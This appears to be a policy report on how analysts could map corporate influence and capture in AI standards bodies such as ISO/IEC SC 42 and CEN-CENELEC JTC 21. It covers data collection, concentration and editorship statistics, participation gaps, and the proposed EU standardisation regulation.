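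The analyst should start with a safety topic, such as how other systems check what an AI agent is allowed to do on someone's behalf, and then look for every organization working on it. The search should cover drafts, official guidance and industry papers as well as finished standards. The analyst should also publish the list of topics and affected groups before collecting data, because someone who chooses them afterwards can make almost any organization look bad.

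Finding the right documents is hard, even at open bodies. Flanagan (2026) points out in *Standards Transparency* that a standards body can publish everything and still leave outsiders unable to tell which documents matter, who has been involved over time or which related projects are competing. The analyst will probably need help from an experienced participant in each body.

The second step is to collect the membership lists, officeholders' names, successive drafts and comments for each document. If a body does not make a record public, the analyst should enter "unknown" rather than zero. Entering zero would make the most secretive committees seem to have the fewest company experts.

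Next, the analyst matches people to employers and clients, with dates. These invented entries show what the data might look like:

| Person | Role | Employer | Client | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Editor at SC 42 | Firm A | None | From January 2025 | Firm's website |
| 2 | Member of a national mirror committee | Consultancy B | Firm A | From March 2025 | Interview |
| 3 | Author of an IETF draft | Firm A | None | Until June 2026 | Draft |
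| 3 | Author of a later IETF draft | Firm C | None | From July 2026 | Draft |

Firm A has three people in this table at the start of June 2026, but one of them appears only because of an interview, so the analyst should calculate each result with and without clients. Person 3 wrote both drafts, but the later one belongs to Firm C.

The fourth step is to link people, organisations and documents across bodies. Linking people requires careful name matching, since one mistake can create a false connection. Links between documents may be more useful. A company's internal policy could become an industry paper, then a draft at SC 42 and finally a European standard. Because the company chose the original wording, it may not need to send anyone to the European committee.

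The analyst can then compute measures such as centrality and shares of participants, offices and adopted wording. It is best to compute these separately for each body before combining the results, because 3GPP's "approved" and the IETF's "adopted" mean different things. The analyst should also state, for each result, how they divided credit for joint documents.

Finally, the analyst checks the measures against interviews and adopted texts. Suppose the measures flag 20 clauses. The analyst could choose 20 similar unflagged clauses, and interviewers who don't know which were flagged could ask participants about all 40. The measures are useful if participants describe unusual pressure from a company on 12 flagged clauses and two unflagged ones, but nearly useless if they describe it on 12 flagged and ten unflagged.

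| Step | What analysts can do today | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Choose topics and documents | Search work programmes and inventories | Rejected proposals and private industry drafts |
| Collect records | Nearly everything at the IETF; much of it at W3C and NIST | Drafts, comments and minutes at SC 42 and JTC 21 |
| Match people to employers | Most IETF authors, IEEE's AI committee and some national mirror committees | Most employers at SC 42 and JTC 21; consultants' clients almost everywhere |
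| Link the bodies | Match authors and officeholders by hand | Shared identifiers for people and firms |
| Compute measures | Exact figures for open records and ranges for the rest | Full membership totals by employer |
| Check the results | Interview participants and compare published texts | Working drafts and the reasons for changes |

Even the standards bodies would have to collect some of this information from others. For its 2025 report on implementing the current EU regulation, CEN took information on the representation of small firms from its national members' annual reports, and gathered much of its data by surveying those members online. A European register of participants would require every national body to record participants' employers in the same way.

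A sensible pilot would cover standards work on AI agents at the IETF, W3C and NIST, where outsiders can already complete most of the steps. It would test the matching and the measures, but it could not show who shapes the standards under the AI Act.

### Finding gaps

To find missing groups, the analyst first lists who a standard would affect. For recruitment software, the list includes job applicants, employers, recruiters and developers. The analyst then records whether each group has a seat, whether its representative attends, and whether they submit anything. Counting only seats would mark JTC 21's environmental coalition as present, despite its passive role.

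An organisation may also have a seat without really speaking for the group it is meant to represent. Trade unions know a lot about work, but most of their members have jobs, and a rejected applicant may have different concerns. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about standards for companies' climate policies, calls for representatives to be accountable to the group they represent and for industry to have no part in choosing them. For each seat, analysts could record whether the representative is accountable to the group and whether industry had a part in the choice.

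To find missing topics, the analyst can make a grid with a row for each topic and a column for each body, then grade every cell:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unknown | The body may be working on the topic, but its records are closed |
| 0 | No project |
| 1 | A proposal or draft |
| 2 | Published information or recommendations |
| 3 | Published requirements, with tests that others can repeat |

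A topic is a gap only if it scores 0 at every standards body. If its highest score is 1 or 2, at least one body is working on it, but none has published a requirement that an auditor could check.

The Frontier Model Forum has published a paper on biosafety thresholds, and NIST has a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do a task. A map that includes these texts would show that dangerous capabilities are covered to some extent, mainly by developers and an American agency. A map based only on SC 42's published plans would probably show a gap there. The more serious gap may be in who takes part, because other countries have no vote on either text.

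### Signs of possible capture

Signs of capture, unlike gaps in participation, concern what participants do. Four signs seem most useful, though each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Indicator | Possible innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A few firms supply most of the people, drafts or hours | Few others have the expertise | Whether others tried to join or had proposals rejected |
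| One employer has people in several national delegations | It has large offices in those countries | Whether the delegations' comments share wording or arguments |
| One employer has far more editors than its share of participants | It volunteers more often | Who else wanted the posts, and how the editors recorded decisions |
| A firm's wording survives although it weakens the standard's public aim | The original requirement was impossible to test | The reasons for the change, and who else supported it |

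Concentration needs a measure that reflects more than the size of the largest firm. One common choice, the Herfindahl index, adds up the squares of the firms' shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

If ten firms each supply 10% of the participants, $H$ is 0.10. If one firm supplies 46% and the other nine supply 6% each, $H$ is about 0.24. Dividing 1 by $H$ gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is ten in the first case and about four in the second. The analyst should count subsidiaries with their parent company, or a multinational could look like several small firms.

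The second indicator matters most where countries vote. Suppose a company has employees on the mirror committees of eight countries and heads two delegations. This gives it eight opportunities to influence a vote rather than eight votes, since other committee members may disagree with it. If the eight countries submit nearly identical comments, the analyst has a reason to ask who drafted them.

For the wording indicator, two people who don't know who proposed each change could judge whether it would bring the text closer to its stated aim or further from it. Suppose a committee adopts 12 of the 20 changes from a firm that would move the text further from its aim (60%), but only four of 20 comparable changes from everyone else (20%). That difference is more informative than the firm's overall success rate, which could be high because the firm submits many harmless corrections. The analyst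 would still need to find out whether the firm had better arguments.

Adding the indicators together into a single "capture score" would be a mistake. A firm with many editors and no surviving self-serving changes could get the same score as a firm with no editors whose changes removed a safety test.

### Six of twenty editorships

Suppose a firm supplies 10% of the participants in each of several standards bodies, which have 20 editorships between them, and its employees hold six. If each body drew its editors at random from its participants, the firm could expect two. The probability that it would get six or more is

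$$P(X \geq 6) = \sum_{k=6}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1%.

Someone looking at one body at a time could easily miss this. If four bodies had five editorships each, the firm might hold two at each of two bodies and one at each of the others. At any one body, the chance of getting at least two out of five is about 8%, and the chance of getting at least one is about 41%. Neither result is very surprising on its own, but holding six of the 20 editorships is.

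The 1.1% is not the probability that the firm is innocent. It is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the bodies had drawn editors at random, which they don't do. They usually need someone willing to spend months on a text, and a firm that pays its staff to do this will supply more volunteers. The result changes a lot if the draw is from the volunteers instead of all participants:

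| Firm's share of volunteers | Expected editorships | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.1% |
| 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 25% | 5 | 38% |
| 30% | 6 | 58% |

If the firm supplies a quarter of the volunteers, six editorships are unremarkable.

The original result could be less striking for two other reasons. If one person usually edits two related documents, the firm may really have won three of ten appointments, and the chance of three or more is about 7%. The analyst may also have checked many firms, and if ten firms each supply 10% of participants, the chance that at least one gets six or more editorships is about 11%.

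The result still justifies a closer look, because random selection from the participants explains it poorly and editors have real power over wording. The analyst should find out who volunteered for each post, whether the committee turned anyone down, and whether the editors' drafts departed from the group's decisions in ways that helped their employer. If nobody else volunteered and the drafts were faithful, the case for capture is weak. But the committee would still depend heavily on one firm, and paying for editors from other organisations might be a good idea.

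### What would open the records

Four kinds of record would make most of these checks possible at SC 42 and JTC 21:

| Record | What it would add | A more limited version |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliations | Concentration, and employers with people in several delegations | Totals by employer for each working group |
| Consultants' clients | Firms that take part through others | Clients with a financial interest in that standard |
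| Minutes | What the group decided and which objections it considered | Decisions and reasons, without speakers' names |
| Comment tables | Who asked for each change and what happened to it | Release when the draft goes to public enquiry |

Comment tables may be the most valuable, because they deal with the text of the standard. ISO and IEC already use a standard form that lists the country behind each comment, the clause, the proposed change and the response. Publishing the completed forms would require little extra writing. However, a company's suggestion would still appear under a country's name, so analysts would also need participants' affiliations.

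The open letter on corporate standards similarly calls on standards bodies to show how they received, assessed and addressed input at every stage, including why they rejected any of it. It also asks for precise definitions of interest groups, warning that broad categories can hide the weight of commercial interests. Such definitions would have prevented much of the confusion over whether JTC 21's consultants count as industry or independents.

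Standards bodies could publish these records voluntarily. The Commission could also press CEN and CENELEC to do so, as the European Ombudsman urged in November 2026. A new law requiring publication would be harder to ignore than pressure from the Commission.

### The proposed EU regulation

The Commission has proposed such a law. 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note, records the proposal's arrival on 6 October 2026 as COM(2026) 780. The proposal would repeal the current law, Regulation 1025/2012. It followed an evaluation in July 2025 and a public consultation that autumn. EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a summary of a hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee, names speed and inclusiveness among the main areas for improvement.

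*Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, describes the clause that is most useful for mapping influence. The clause would require the European standards bodies, and other organisations that the Commission designates to write standards, to publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard.

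How much this duty would reveal about JTC 21 depends on what counts as a stakeholder. A list of experts and their employers would settle most of the argument about the committee's make-up, while a list of the national bodies that appointed them would add almost nothing. If the duty applies only at the European level, companies' seats on national mirror committees could also remain hidden.

The proposal would also strengthen the obligations of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small and medium-sized firms, civil society, academics and public authorities are effectively represented, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The current law requires the European bodies to encourage some of these groups to participate. "Ensure" sounds stricter than "encourage", but its effect would depend on whether anyone checks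 the results and what happens when a group is missing.

Other parts of the proposal could make participation harder. The Commission expects its changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, partly through clearer deadlines. Interim documents could also help companies show they comply with the law before the full standard is ready. Companies would get guidance sooner, but a consumer group that took a year and a half to learn the process could miss important decisions.

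The Commission also wants to let other standards organisations do technical work when a need is urgent or highly specialised. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ welcomes this because many important computing standards come from bodies outside the official European system. For AI, the change could bring in people who know the technology better. It would also give companies another place to seek the wording they want, so a map of only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would become less complete.

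Free access to standards could weaken one argument for keeping working documents secret. The proposal would create repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law. The Commission had opposed releasing JTC 21's working documents partly because CEN and CENELEC sell the finished standards. If the finished standards are free to read, releasing early drafts is unlikely to reduce sales by much.

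### Reactions to the proposal

In a statement published as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three organisations representing small firms, Small Business Standards, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, were pleased that the proposal broadly kept the existing framework for including stakeholders. But they feared that it would limit their representatives to "standardisation activities in support of Union legislation", and they wanted guarantees that the cost of free access would not reduce funding for small firms' experts.

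They have a stake in that funding, but their concern about scope matters for AI. If EU-funded representatives could work only on standards the Commission had requested, they might have to stop following many of SC 42's projects. European committees often adopt SC 42's texts later, after the main choices have been made. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), dated 3 December, the three organisations welcomed the proposal's objectives and called for stronger representation of small firms.

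Most reactions from standards bodies came before the proposal was published. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* supports revising the regulation alongside the EU's general framework for product law and its rules on market surveillance, so that the three fit together. This support does not commit CEN and CENELEC to naming experts' employers, the change that would matter most for mapping influence. The IETF's architecture board also commented on the planned revision (IAB, 2025).

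OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and open standards, was more enthusiastic. Adach, writing for the organisation, called the revision a welcome step and expected it to benefit open-source communities significantly. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, still have to agree on the law. Experts will probably have finished many of the first AI Act standards by the time they do.

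### Objections to mapping

A map that names only companies could still identify a firm's only expert on a committee, and that person could then face harassment over a controversial clause. Standards bodies can reduce the risk by naming only convenors, editors and heads of delegation, and publishing totals for everyone else. They could merge groups of fewer than five people and exempt anyone with a credible safety concern. Editors would lose some privacy, but that seems fair because they control the wording of rules that others must follow.

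Openness might also make experts less willing to compromise. An engineer may privately accept a stricter test than their employer wants, but keep quiet if the employer will read the minutes. This is a good reason not to publish transcripts, but a weaker reason to hide affiliations or decisions. A committee could wait until the public enquiry, then publish its decisions and reasons without speakers' names. Engineers at the IETF write standards with a public archive, though they also talk privately and chose to join a body that works this way.

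JTC 21 could test the effect of openness by publishing minutes for a random half of its new projects and comparing their attendance, comments and delays with those of the other half. If experts in the open groups stopped raising objections, the committee would have evidence for keeping some discussions private.

Firms would probably try to game the measures, as some reportedly did when analysts counted their submissions to 3GPP. A company with too many editors could get a friendly consultancy to supply the next one, and a standards body could fill a gap in the grid by registering a project that nobody works on. Having consultancies disclose their clients would deal with the first problem, and grading projects on their content would deal with the second. Using several indicators also helps, because a company can give up an editorship fairly easily, but if it still gets its way, its preferred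 wording will keep appearing in the adopted text. Analysts should avoid league tables, which give companies a reason to chase a higher score.

Governments could use the map against rivals. If Chinese participants ranked first, for example, American politicians might decide to keep them out of a committee, even if most of them worked on uncontroversial details. Europe also wants influence, and the Commission's executive vice-president, Stéphane Séjourné, introduced the new proposal by saying that "Europe must continue to set the rules".

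The best remedy is to report companies and types of interest first and apply the same thresholds to every company, wherever it is based. If country figures are necessary, analysts should give them both by participants' residence and by their employers' headquarters. They should also report attendance separately from adopted changes. Governments could still make crude rankings from the public data, but others could use the same data to challenge them.
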